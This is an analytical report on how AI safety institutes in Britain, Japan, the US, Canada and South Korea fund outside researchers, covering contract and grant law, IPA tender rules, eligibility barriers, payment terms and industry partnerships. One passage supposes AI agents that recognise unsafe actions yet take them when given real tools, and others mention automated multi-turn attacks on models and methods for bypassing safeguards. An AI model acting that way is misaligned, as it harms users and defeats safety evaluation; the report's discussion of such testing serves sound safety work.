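In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged a reported $250 million to AI safety research in Britain. According to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), the donation is computing power, worth $50 million a year for five years. The recipients include Imperial College London and two research laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. Imperial did not say which projects or departments would benefit.

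EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the support as computing capacity rather than grant payments. British cloud companies are to provide it, but Nvidia had not decided which ones or on what terms. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups that work on subjects such as molecular biology, quantum error correction and forecasting risks to infrastructure, so that money would not pay independent safety researchers either.

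At Koskinen's estimate of $60,000 a year for a mid-career researcher in Japan, $50 million in cash would employ about 830 people for a year. The same value in computing time would employ no one, though it could still be very useful. Researchers who test AI agents may have to run them thousands of times, and trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) lists such tests as one purpose of the pledge. A university team that has money for salaries but no computers might prefer the computing time to a small grant.

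Free computing can also save a group money, but only if the group was already paying for computing. If a laboratory spends $200,000 a year on cloud services and Nvidia's partners start paying instead, the laboratory might be able to hire three researchers at Koskinen's price, provided the original funder lets it spend the money on salaries. A volunteer group with no cloud bill saves nothing, so although it can run larger experiments in the evenings, its members still need other jobs.

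The pledge is also easy to mistake for part of UK AISI's budget. The summary above trend's report describes Nvidia as supporting UK AISI, while Carrillo and EconoTimes name universities and their laboratories as the recipients. Adding the $250 million to UK AISI's annual funding would count a private company's computers as public money and five years of computing as one year's.

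## Contracts and grants in law

A well-funded institute still needs legal authority to pay a particular person for a particular purpose, and authority to buy things is easier to get than authority to give money away. In the United States, the heads of federal agencies have general power to sign contracts. NGMA's *Assistance and acquisition key differences from the perspective of an acquisition professional*, a paper from an association of grant managers, points out that no similar set of laws covers assistance such as grants. An agency therefore needs a law that allows it to make grants.

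An official who signs a contract must describe in advance what the state wants and later check that it arrived, which is easy enough for a dataset but hard for a researcher's hunch. A grant does not require a product, but the official must be able to justify giving public money to one applicant rather than another.

### What IPA has the power to fund

IPA signs J-AISI's contracts, so J-AISI can spend money only in ways open to IPA. IPA's statement of operations, which ministers approve, sets out how the agency carries out its legal tasks. The April 2025 version covers developing software, evaluating IT systems, running cybersecurity courses and professional exams, conducting surveys, and investigating cyberattacks on gas and electricity companies. It does not list research grants. The introduction mentions assistance to information-processing businesses, but the only financial help in the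 detailed articles is guaranteeing debts. IPA may also do incidental work, but only if its listed tasks require it.

IPA can, however, commission others to do part of its own work if this is efficient and likely to give excellent results, so it can pay for a researcher's project if the project also counts as one of IPA's tasks. A study of how AI agents fail would probably fit the broad category of "surveys on information processing", but a fellowship that gave a promising person a year to decide what to study probably would not.

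The government has since added to IPA's powers. METI's outline of a 2025 bill proposed letting IPA invest in a company that makes advanced chips, contribute buildings and equipment to it, and guarantee its bonds and loans. METI would choose the company through an open call. By September, IPA had criteria for using these powers. *情報処理の促進に関する法律第47条第１項第13号及び第15号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025) requires IPA to have knowledgeable staff, monitor the risks and explain its decisions to the government. A 2026 bill would give IPA further tasks, such as helping businesses handle government data safely, but like the earlier additions, these do not include awarding research grants.

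Lacking the power to make grants is therefore a real legal obstacle, but legislators could remove it. They let an IT agency invest in a chipmaker once chips became a priority. Nobody appears to have proposed a similar change for AI safety research.

### How an IPA contract works, step by step

PwC Consulting's June 2025 contract to help update Japan's AI guidelines for business is a good example of the procedure.

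**Specification.** Under IPA's detailed accounting rules, the department that needs a purchase writes down what it needs, why, and by when. IPA's president approves the request and the finance department handles the purchase. In this case, IPA wanted a survey of AI governance in Japan and abroad, about 15 interviews, two updates of the guidelines, and English translations of the changes. The contractor also had to run a committee of about 20 experts, whom IPA and METI would choose, and deliver the minutes of each interview within three working days.

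**Notice.** IPA must normally advertise a tender at least ten days before the bidding date, or five days if it is urgent. It published this one on 29 May, took questions until 11 June and accepted bids until 17 June. On the last day for questions, it deleted one of the criteria for scoring proposals.

IPA can restrict a tender to bidders of a certain size and financial condition. Bidders for this tender needed a grade of A, B or C in the government's common register of suppliers, so a researcher outside the register could not bid.

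**Selection.** IPA sets a ceiling price before it sees the bids. Under its accounting rules, the lowest bid below the ceiling normally wins, and tied bidders draw lots. For the guidelines, IPA also scored quality, with up to 265 points for the proposal and 133 for the price. A bidder with excellent ideas could therefore beat a cheaper rival, but only if those ideas were about the work IPA had specified.

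PwC's contract was for a completed piece of work. Under the draft terms, IPA would pay nothing for unfinished work, whatever the reason, and could deduct 0.1% of the price for each day of delay. IPA would own the copyright and any inventions, and the contractor would need written permission to publish the results. A consultancy is used to such terms, but a researcher whose career depends on publications might reasonably refuse them. When IPA commissions work from national and other public universities, it can accept their standard terms instead, but its statement of operations does not extend this option to private non-profits.

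IPA has ten days to inspect what it receives, and can ask outside experts to help if the work is too specialised for its staff. The finance department cannot pay without a record that the work passed inspection.

IPA can skip the competition if, for example, only one supplier can do the job, there is an emergency, or a tender attracts no bids. It can also sign a contract for services directly if it expects to pay no more than ¥2 million, though it should normally get two quotes first. That is about $13,000, or eleven weeks of a researcher's time at the cost Koskinen estimates. J-AISI could apparently buy a short study from an independent researcher this way without a change in the law. But if it split a year's work into five such contracts, auditors might well suspect it of avoiding a tender.

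IPA may also exclude individuals when it checks whether anyone can compete with a supplier it has in mind. Under its *「情報処理安全確保支援士講習管理システムの一部改修（EMV 3-Dセキュア対応）業務」に係る事前確認公募* (2024), a notice for changes to a card-payment system, any qualified challenger would have triggered a full tender, but only legal entities such as companies or associations could apply.

### Britain has separate rules for grants and purchases

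Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, covers contracts in which a public body pays for goods, services or building works. Its main rules apply above certain thresholds, such as roughly £135,000 when a central government department buys services. The department normally advertises the contract, assesses bids against published criteria and chooses the "most advantageous tender", which need not be the cheapest. It must tell losing bidders how it assessed their bids, then usually wait eight working days before signing. It must also consider whether small firms face barriers that it could remove.

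A true grant falls outside the Act, and the government's grant standard applies instead. A grant to a business may also have to comply with subsidy law. Officials cannot avoid the Act by calling a purchase a grant, because whether the Act applies depends on what the department gets for its money.

The Act also exempts contracts for research and development services that are meant to benefit the public. UK AISI could probably use this exemption to contract with a university for a study that anyone could read. Parliament exempted ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research, from the Act altogether.

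UK AISI has an advantage over J-AISI because it is part of a ministry, DSIT, and ministers have had a broad power to support scientific research since the Science and Technology Act 1965. When UK AISI wanted to offer grants in 2024, it did not need Parliament to add grant-making to a list of tasks, but it still had to find the staff and money to run the scheme.

### American law offers more choices

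In the *Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977* (1978), the U.S. Congress found that uncertainty about the terms "contract" and "grant" had led to inconsistent practice among agencies, and it set out when they should use each form. According to Thompson Grants' *Distinctions Between Grants, Cooperative Agreements and Contracts*, the choice depends on the "principal purpose" of the deal, so a purchase for the government's own use needs a procurement contract even if the public will also benefit.

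The Act also recognises a third form, the cooperative agreement. Colorado State University's *Federal Award Mechanisms* (2019) explains that grants and cooperative agreements both support a public purpose and follow the same general rules. Under a cooperative agreement, however, the agency expects to be substantially involved. OpenGrants' *What is the difference between a grant and a contract?* interprets this as taking part in the work rather than just monitoring it.

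Two more forms of agreement come from other laws. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and know-how with an outside partner, but it cannot give the partner money. An "other transaction" is an agreement that falls outside most of the rules for contracts and grants. An agency can use one only if Congress has authorised it to, as Congress first did for NASA in 1958.

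The US institute was part of NIST, the federal standards agency, which can use all five forms for its AI work under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020:

| Form | Main use | Can NIST pay the partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Buying something for the government | Yes |
| Grant | Supporting the recipient's own work | Yes |
| Cooperative agreement | Supporting work in which NIST takes part | Yes |
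| Cooperative research and development agreement | Joint research with shared staff and equipment | No |
| Other transaction | Work that the standard forms suit badly | Yes |

A "cooperative agreement" can pay a researcher's salary, but a "cooperative research and development agreement", despite the similar name, cannot. NIST used the second kind for the institute's consortium of more than 200 organisations, announced in February 2024, so an organisation could be a member without receiving any public money.

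OpenGrants notes that the government usually buys the results of a contract, while inventions made under a grant usually stay with the recipient. A company that fails to win a contract can file a formal bid protest, but a rejected grant applicant has no equivalent right. OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a US energy department page, points out that grants are still contracts in the broad legal sense, since recipients have to meet the conditions of the award.

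NIST therefore had the legal power to fund outside researchers, which IPA appears to lack. NIST soon ran into trouble over how it planned to choose them.

### The letter to NIST in December 2023

On 14 December 2023, about six weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI led to the creation of the US institute, six members of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led the group. Both parties' leaders on two subcommittees, Haley Stevens, Mike Collins, Valerie Foushee and Jay Obernolte, also signed.

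The next day, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee published the main passages in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The members accepted that the institute would fund outside research, but they wanted NIST to award the money transparently, hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and brief the committee on the institute's process and use of funds.

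The members also criticized AI safety research itself, writing that its findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. The members thought it could take years just to develop good ways to evaluate successive generations of language models, and said the work should not be "rushed at the expense of doing it right".

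Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that House members were concerned about NIST funding organisations outside the government. Their letter did not name any organisations, and *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that NIST had not disclosed which groups it intended to fund. The press coverage focused on RAND, a large think tank that also received money from Open Philanthropy, a major private funder of AI safety research.

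In response, a NIST spokesperson said that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process to support collaborative research opportunities" and had not made any decisions, according to Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of the same press report. This was a partial concession if the members feared that NIST would choose recipients privately, but NIST did not commit to a date, an amount or even a competition.

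It is unclear whether NIST then dropped, delayed or changed its plans. A lack of money may have been as big an obstacle as the letter. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators asked the Senate's budget leaders in January for $10 million to set up the institute. NIST had apparently been planning to fund outsiders before Congress gave the institute a budget.

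The rules the members were defending can also help small groups. An open competition would have taken longer than having NIST give the money directly to a large think tank, but it would have let an independent researcher with a better proposal apply. The U.S. Code lists encouraging competition for grants and cooperative agreements as one of the purposes of the 1977 Act.

The case for merit review is more mixed. It protects taxpayers from paying for weak work and can help an unknown applicant beat a famous one. But in a young field whose researchers disagree about definitions, the choice of reviewers can decide the outcome. Reviewers from established fields might reject a good proposal because it uses unfamiliar methods, while reviewers from within AI safety might approve their friends' work. The members were right to worry about favoritism, but stricter review by outsiders could cause more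 good proposals to be rejected.

A record of reasons at least lets other people check the decision. IPA normally has 72 days to publish a contract's details, including the supplier and the price, and must give its reason if it held no competition. Because of this rule, anyone can look up what J-AISI's larger contractors earned. Without it, researchers who suspected that the money always went to the same companies would have a much harder time showing it.

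### Buying research before anyone knows the answer

The rules work less well when an official cannot know in advance what the research should produce, as with the question-and-answer datasets in METI's January plan for J-AISI, one of which could cover AI agents.

Suppose a small group wins a contract to build the dataset for agents. After two months, it finds that agents correctly identify unsafe actions when asked, but take those actions anyway when given real tools. This finding would be important because it would mean the planned dataset could make a dangerous agent look safe. But if the contract had the same terms as the one for the AI guidelines, IPA would owe the group nothing until it delivered the dataset. The group would have to persuade IPA to change the specification or finish a dataset it no longer believed in. With a grant, the group could more easily spend the remaining money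 studying the problem it had found.

IPA would have a reason to be strict, because a contractor that had fallen behind could also claim that the original task was no longer worth doing, and an official without technical expertise might not be able to tell the difference.

A better contract could solve much of this problem. IPA could first buy a three-month study of how to test agents, with a report as the deliverable, and decide what to build after reading it. The report would be worth paying for even if it concluded that question-and-answer tests do not work. IPA's rules already allow it to pay for part of a job after an inspection. They also allow contracts that last beyond the end of the fiscal year, as long as IPA can change them if its finances change.

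The stages would need to be in the same contract. If IPA signed a separate contract for the second stage, it would normally have to hold another tender. A larger company could then win that tender using the first group's report, which IPA would own.

The specification can also be broad. Agencies usually cannot describe research methods precisely in advance, so American procurement rules allow them to publish a "broad agency announcement" that names a general area of interest, invite different proposals and have scientists review them. The winners may receive contracts, even though the selection closely resembles a grant competition.

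IPA has a similar procedure called a planning competition, in which the proposal with the highest score wins. IPA used one in August 2026 to find a contractor to value chipmaking facilities. The work runs until March 2028, and IPA pays after checking the contractor's costs. That work is unrelated to AI safety, but a J-AISI research project could use the same form of competition and run for just as long.

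IPA has also adapted commissions to more experimental work. IPA's *2022年度未踏ターゲット事業委託契約事務処理要領* (2022) is a manual for participants in Mitou Target, an IPA programme that supports developers working on new technologies. It includes a schedule of provisional payments, which IPA makes before it settles the final costs, and a procedure for changing the work plan. Participants must keep daily work logs and submit progress reports. J-AISI could probably offer similar terms to outside researchers without a new law, as long as their work fell under one of IPA's existing tasks.

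## Conditions that small groups and individuals cannot meet

Even when an institute has money and the legal power to award it, many outside researchers cannot apply. UK AISI wanted its 2024 systemic safety grants to reach "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated", according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, its Q&A for applicants. But each applicant needed a host organisation that employed the project leader. The host could be a university, a business, a civil society organisation or a government body. A host outside academia had to be eligible for British subsidies and offer a research environment "of international standing", which a small group might find hard to show.

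### Who may apply

UK AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, offering £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits in any country (UK AISI, 2025). It also leads the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund it shares with the Canadian institute, companies and foundations. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines the kinds of organisation that qualify. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR runs the national institute's research programme. Its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. In Japan, Mitsubishi Research Institute won IPA's March 2026 tender for J-AISI.

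The table shows who could lead an application or bid.

| Applicant | Systemic grants, 2024 | Challenge Fund, 2025 | Alignment Project, 2025 | Canadian catalyst call, 2025 | IPA tender, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with no employer | No | No | Yes, usually through a host | No | Not barred, but needs a supplier grade and an employee |
| New non-profit | Possibly, if in the UK | Yes, after checks | Yes, after checks | No | Only with a grade of A, B or C |
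| For-profit start-up | Possibly, if in the UK | Not listed | Yes, usually for investment in return for shares | No | Only with a grade of A, B or C |
| University team | Yes, if in the UK | Yes | Yes | Yes, if led by Canadian faculty | Only with a grade of A, B or C |
| Foreign group | Only as a partner, with up to 30% of the grant | Yes, if academic or non-profit | Yes, after checks | No | Needs the same grade and must bid in Japanese |

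The Alignment Project is the most open of the five. On its website, UK AISI invites any "independent team worldwide" to apply, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host for the whole grant, which rules out most PhD students as leaders. UK AISI told independent researchers that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money, but did not say whether that organisation would also have to employ them.

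An unaffiliated researcher in Britain can also join someone else's project as a subcontractor or consultant. The host institution pays the researcher and, in the Alignment Project, takes responsibility for choosing them. Under the systemic grants, the host normally got back only 80% of the full cost of a subcontract. A university might accept these terms for a well-known expert but has little reason to accept them for a stranger.

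Small groups may also have missed the Challenge Fund because its advertisement misstated who it was for. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's website for public contracts, marked the fund as suitable for small businesses but not for voluntary and community organisations, so a charity that trusted the notice would have had no reason to read further. UK AISI's own rules listed non-profits and left out businesses. The mistake was probably carelessness, since the notice also gives the same start and end date for projects.

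Canada's catalyst call is clearer, requiring project leaders to have a faculty post at a Canadian university. Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that all ten projects in the previous round also had university-based leaders.

### A tender that almost anyone may enter on paper

IPA's March 2026 tender does not exclude individuals or foreigners. A foreign bidder may sign the bid instead of stamping it with a seal, and a minor may bid with the necessary consent. IPA also waives deposits for bidders.

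The supplier grade is a bigger obstacle. It comes from a points score based on factors such as turnover, capital and years in business. An older table from Japan's environment ministry assigns service contracts worth ¥30 million or more to suppliers in grade A. IPA was more lenient, accepting grades B and C for work that ended up costing ¥36.3 million. But it did not accept the lowest grade, D, where a new non-profit with little income would probably start.

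The contractor must also put a regular employee in charge of the work, and a person working alone has no employees. Bidders must show that they have done similar work and have people experienced in technical writing, AI, running meetings, working in English and making business videos. They must also have backup staff and bid for the whole job. A zero on any compulsory item disqualifies the whole bid, so a group of three that is excellent at testing AI systems could fail because none of them has made a business video.

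These requirements suit the job, which was to run a task force, write reports and make five explanatory videos, but they would be a poor way to choose a researcher.

Funders also run background checks. IPA's contractor must disclose its owners and directors, and the nationality, employer and experience of everyone on the project. Foreign staff without permanent residence must give their passport numbers. UK AISI verifies each applicant's legal registration and stops the application if it finds signs of financial instability. A start-up may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain small subsidies over three financial years.

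A researcher could set up a non-profit to meet the rule on employers, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes the costs of registering an organisation, opening its bank account and building its website. The systemic grants programme referred applicants outside academia to Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for non-academic organisations*. This guidance bases salary claims on payroll tax records, which a group of volunteers does not have until it can pay someone.

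### What a ¥10 million contract can cost the winner

Suppose a three-person non-profit in Tokyo wins a one-year contract for ¥10 million. The client pays at the end and limits overhead to 10% of the project's direct costs, such as researchers' salaries. The overhead limit is invented, but payment at the end is a real IPA term, which IPA also used in a J-AISI tender in 2025. By Koskinen's estimate of researcher costs, ¥10 million pays for about one full-time post, so the three would probably work part-time.

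With the 10% limit, the ¥10 million price covers ¥9.09 million of direct costs and ¥0.91 million of overhead. But if the group's rent, accounting and other overhead come to 30% of its direct costs, or ¥2.73 million, the project costs ¥11.82 million and the group loses ¥1.82 million even if everything goes well.

The group also has to pay its staff while it waits for the client's money. It must find ¥11.8 million, of which the client will eventually cover ¥10 million. On IPA's terms, payment for work from April to March could arrive at the end of May, 14 months after the work starts. Getting a bank to lend ¥12 million to a group with no assets is harder than paying the interest, which would be about ¥240,000 at 3%.

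IPA pays nothing for unfinished work and can charge 10% of the price if it cancels because the contractor missed the deadline through its own fault. Suppose one of the three leaves in the tenth month and the others cannot finish alone. By then the group could have spent ¥9.9 million, and it could receive nothing and owe another ¥1 million.

Much of this risk comes from when funders pay. The Challenge Fund at first paid once a project was complete. About three months after opening it, UK AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears to ease the pressure on smaller organisations. If each monthly payment arrived a month after the claim, the group in Tokyo would be waiting for about ¥1.7 million at any time instead of ¥10 million. The Alignment Project also pays monthly, after recipients report on their milestones, and may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

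Monthly payment would not remove the loss on overhead, because that loss depends on how much overhead the funder allows. UK AISI offers three options in the Alignment Project: no overhead, 20% of labour costs, or a figure the applicant calculates and officials review. CIFAR lists only direct costs, although these include the time support staff spend on the project. The table applies different rules to the same ¥10 million, with a true overhead of 30% in each case.

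| Overhead the funder allows | Direct costs, ¥ million | Overhead paid, ¥ million | Group's loss, ¥ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10% of direct costs | 9.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 20% of labour costs, if all direct costs are labour | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| The full 30% | 7.7 | 2.3 | 0 |

A funder that limits overhead payments gets more research for its money, ¥9.1 million worth instead of the ¥7.7 million it would get by paying the full overhead. But a limit only works if recipients can cover the rest of their overhead from other income. A university often can, but a new non-profit may have no other income and would then have to underpay its staff, seek donations or turn the award down.

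Some funders will not pay the full cost. Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for ODA funded programmes*, which covers British foreign aid projects, has the same three options as UK AISI but does not allow "full overhead recovery". IPA's tender is better because it sets no separate limit on overhead, and a bid earns only 16 of the 480 available points for each 10% it falls below the ceiling price. A group with a strong proposal could charge for its real overhead without hurting its chances much.

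### Why people turn down short awards

UK AISI recommends a length of four to six months for the Alignment Project grants it funds directly, although projects with other funders in the coalition can last up to two years. IPA's contract with Mitsubishi Research Institute also ran for about six months. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Discovery*, a 2026 competition unconnected with UK AISI, limited projects to three months.

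One applicant to the Alignment Project asked how anybody could hire a researcher if projects had to start two weeks after the funding decision. UK AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into the timetable and ask for a later start. This is a reasonable answer for a university with other posts to offer, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to leave a permanent job for a short-term one.

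At the salary in Koskinen's estimate, six months of work pays $20,000, and the researcher might have to move house or country for it. In the Alignment Project's first round, up to 14 weeks could pass between the application deadline and the start of work. If the wait for the next award were similar, someone with a six-month award would have to apply again after about 12 weeks to avoid a gap in funding, probably before there were any results to show. Someone with a four-month award would have to apply after about three weeks.

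The risk of losing funding grows with each renewal. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of renewal each time, which is generous. To work for three years on six-month awards, the researcher needs five renewals in a row, and the chance of getting them all is about 33%. With one-year awards, the researcher needs two renewals and the chance is 64%, while a single three-year award needs none.

Newcomers face a further difficulty because UK AISI does not pay for training through the Alignment Project. It expects teams to already have the skills they need, which makes sense for a four-month project. A physicist who wanted to move into AI safety would first have to learn the subject at their own expense.

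Short awards let an institute try out an unknown group without risking much money, and they suit some studies that take only a few months. UK AISI planned to use the first phase of its systemic grants to identify promising directions for larger grants later. For a small group, it matters a lot whether the larger grant arrives before the first one runs out. CIFAR has moved towards longer awards. Its first catalyst grants were C$100,000 for one year, and the 2025 call offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years. The newer grants pay less per year, but a postdoctoral researcher has more reason to accept a two-year position.

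### How much work it takes to apply

Little evidence exists on how much time AI safety groups spend on applications. UK AISI received over a hundred applications in the Challenge Fund's first three months and acknowledged that budgeting was "a common source of confusion". It then published guidance on costs and held a second webinar, but didn't report how many hours people had spent or how many had given up. Koskinen counted 20 to 25 applications in his circle. If each took one person a week, together they took about five months of work.

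Application forms vary a lot. For the first stage of the Alignment Project, an applicant writes up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Only shortlisted applicants write a full proposal, and a researcher at UK AISI helps them improve it. CIFAR asks every applicant for a detailed budget, CVs and up to seven pages on the project, although it expected to fund no more than six projects. IPA wanted four printed copies of the proposal and a CD or DVD, delivered by hand or registered post within a period of two working days.

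For its systemic grants, UK AISI also asked only applicants who reached the final panel for a detailed budget. They were told they had reached it in mid-December and had to prepare the budget over Christmas, by 9 January. A university has a finance office to do this, but in a small non-profit the same person may be doing the research, the budget and the background checks.

### What the conditions are for

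Requiring a host makes it easier to recover misspent money. If an Alignment Project grant ends early without a good reason, the funders may ask for part of it back, and an organisation with accounts and a registered address is easier to pursue than someone who has moved abroad. A host can also deal with employment law and ethics approval. But other public bodies don't require one. IPA's innovation department pays individuals directly, and Britain's ARIA (2024) has a standard grant agreement for them. For small awards, an identity check and payment in instalments would probably be enough. A host is a reasonable requirement for larger awards, but the institute could help applicants find one.

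Payment in arrears protects the funder against fraud and work that is never done, but it is probably the easiest condition to relax. If a funder paid two months in advance and released the rest against receipts, it would risk about ¥1.7 million on the ¥10 million contract. That is much less than the ¥10 million the group has to find when payment comes at the end.

Earlier payment would also reduce the need for strict financial checks. Officials want to know that a group will survive until the end of the project, and a new non-profit with little in the bank may well not last a year without income. Monthly payments would make the same bank balance much less worrying. A careful group would also want some insurance. Neither UK AISI's guidance for the Alignment Project nor IPA's tender requires it, but IPA's contractor is liable for damage it causes, normally up to the full contract price.

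Security checks are easier to justify. Some safety researchers work with methods for getting around a model's safeguards or with information about dangerous weapons, and a government has good reason to ask who will see this material. IPA's contractor also handled confidential information from companies. But a researcher who tests publicly available models and publishes everything learns no secrets from the institute. The checks could depend on what the researcher will have access to, so that a foreign student testing a public model would not need the same clearance as someone who tests unreleased systems.

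Residence rules help a government spend its taxpayers' money at home, and they make checks and refunds simpler. UK AISI required a British project leader in 2024 but accepted foreign applicants to both of its 2025 funds, so it evidently did not find such rules essential. Language requirements are partly a matter of staffing, because IPA needs assessors who can read the proposals. It may also want a contract that a Japanese court can interpret easily. But IPA already required this contractor to produce videos and a report summary in English, so accepting research proposals in English would not be a large change.

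IPA has a good reason to own a tool it plans to maintain, but much less reason to own a researcher's findings. UK AISI lets grant recipients keep their intellectual property. The Alignment Project gives its funders a free licence to use it, and the systemic grants required recipients to share what they learned and release any software as open source. Either way, the public can use the work and the researcher can build on it afterwards.

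Funders would find it hardest to stop requiring a track record, because it is one of the few signs that an applicant can do the work. UK AISI told people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. If it dropped this condition, it would fund more projects that fail. But it could accept other evidence that a newcomer could produce without first winning a grant, such as a replication of a published experiment or a few weeks of paid trial work.

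## Arrangements with industry partners

Koskinen's complaint about J-AISI's "industry partners" covers several arrangements, and in most of them the partner receives no money. Companies can advise an institute for years without pay, and those that win contracts need not sit on its committees. The table separates five arrangements that people often confuse. A seconded employee works at the institute temporarily while keeping a job with another employer.

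| Arrangement | Who usually joins | Which way money moves | How it can shut others out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal partnership | Public laboratories, sometimes AI companies | Often neither way, since each side pays for its own work | The institute may turn to its partners first when it needs research |
| Consortium or working group | Companies, industry associations, universities | Usually neither way | Members hear about plans early, and officials may decide who joins |
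| Seconded staff | Employees of companies, ministries or laboratories | Either employer may pay the salary, or they share it | A group of three can rarely spare anyone |
| Paid contract | Whoever wins the tender | From the institute to the contractor | Supplier grades and points for past work |
| Company money in a public fund | AI companies and other donors | From the company to the fund, then to researchers | Donors may influence the choice of topics |

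Companies contribute to Britain's Alignment Project in the last of these ways. J-AISI has some version of the other four, but no known fund of this kind.

### J-AISI's partners and members

J-AISI has partnership agreements with five public bodies: AIST, IPA, the communications laboratory NICT, the research institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics (NII). Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes the agreements as covering joint research, advice to J-AISI, and help spreading information and coordinating with other organisations. It does not mention payment.

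The partners mostly contribute work they do anyway. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists 20 projects they have registered. NICT's entries include a data project with a consortium of ten companies, which NICT announced in August 2023, six months before J-AISI existed. RIKEN's include papers from 2022. Only one of the 20, a project with NII on automatically attacking a model over several turns of conversation, lists J-AISI as a joint participant. The partnership therefore probably costs J-AISI very little. The partners get a say in how J-AISI is run, because they sit on its steering committee alongside ministry officials.

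Private companies take part mainly through the Business Demonstration Working Group, which J-AISI set up in March 2025 and which now has more than 30 member organisations. According to Japan AI Safety Institute's *事業実証WGの取組について* (2025), Ubie, a health technology company, leads the healthcare subgroup and AIST leads the robotics subgroup. IPA and J-AISI lead two others, on data quality and conformity assessment. The healthcare and robotics subgroups each choose uses of AI, work out what could go wrong, prepare test data and try out an evaluation.

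In its February 2026 tender for running the group, IPA required new members to be recommended by the ministry responsible for their field and then approved by the steering committee. It expected mostly companies, industry associations and academics. A robot manufacturer probably knows the right official at METI. A non-profit could also join in principle, but it is not obvious which ministry would recommend a three-person group that studies deception in language models.

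The task force on J-AISI's evaluation environment is smaller and more commercial. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) names 11 members, all companies, and adds that there are others. The 11 are three NTT group companies, NEC, Fujitsu, Microsoft, SB Intuitions, Preferred Networks, Nomura Research Institute, Citadel AI and Ridge-i. Members tried J-AISI's free testing tool and reported its problems. The task force also interviewed four outside experts: two from Kyoto University, one from an industry association and one from a law firm. J-AISI gives their fields as business practice and law, so the task force apparently did not interview anyone for their technical knowledge of AI safety.

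Task force members are unpaid. In its March 2026 tender for a contractor to run the task force, IPA describes them as volunteers and expects about six meetings. If each meeting takes two days with preparation, a member gives up about 12 days, worth about $3,000 at Koskinen's estimate for a researcher. A company can treat that as marketing, and even a small non-profit could probably afford it. Getting in may be harder, because J-AISI must approve each member and the tender, like the one for the working group, is aimed mainly at companies and industry associations.

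Members can still earn money through a separate agreement. If the task force's testing becomes too much for volunteers, the contractor may pay members or outsiders to do it. The working group's contractor may also hire members or other companies to help with demonstrations, and it pays outside experts to give talks. Small groups may be able to get work as subcontractors, because the supplier grade that prevents many of them from bidding applies only to bidders. But the contractor chooses its subcontractors, and a consultancy in a hurry will probably choose someone it already knows.

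### People with two jobs

Akiko Murakami, J-AISI's director since April 2024, is also chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan and its parent company, according to J-AISI's July 2026 overview. An insurer has an interest in better ways to measure AI risk because it has to price risks. Murakami also chairs the steering committee, which approves the working group's members.

That is a potential conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that Sompo has gained from it. Sompo is not among the named members of the task force or the known contractors, and J-AISI discloses Murakami's posts. The arrangement may have a bigger effect on which problems seem important, because someone who manages data at a large company will know what large companies worry about when they adopt AI.

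Murakami also knows how IPA supports individuals. Murakami's slide deck *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (2025) lists a post as project manager in Mitou Advanced, one of the IPA programmes that back developers' own projects. Unfamiliarity with that kind of funding is therefore unlikely to be why J-AISI doesn't offer it.

One of the deputy directors, Satoshi Sekine, is a professor at NII, advises several companies and has founded two. In October 2025 Sekine presented a project to build a Japanese safety benchmark for generative AI and invited others to join, in slides titled *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い* (Sekine, 2025). Joining the project is one of the easier ways for an outside researcher to work with J-AISI, but the invitation does not offer funding. J-AISI has about 30 full-time and part-time staff. It is not clear how many are on loan from companies or who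 pays them.

J-AISI and Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation on 29 October 2025. J-AISI describes the agreement as supporting a trusted AI ecosystem, and its account mentions no payment in either direction. The agreement gives Anthropic a regular contact in the Japanese government and J-AISI a contact at a company whose models it may want to test.

### Consortia in South Korea and the United States

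Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's institute when it opened in November 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that they agreed to cooperate on policy research, evaluation, and research and development. It does not mention payment, and such memorandums normally record intentions without committing a budget. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that hold back their competitiveness.

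The consortium that NIST convened around the US institute was much larger, with more than 200 organisations. Its members signed cooperative research and development agreements, under which they could give NIST money but NIST could not pay them.

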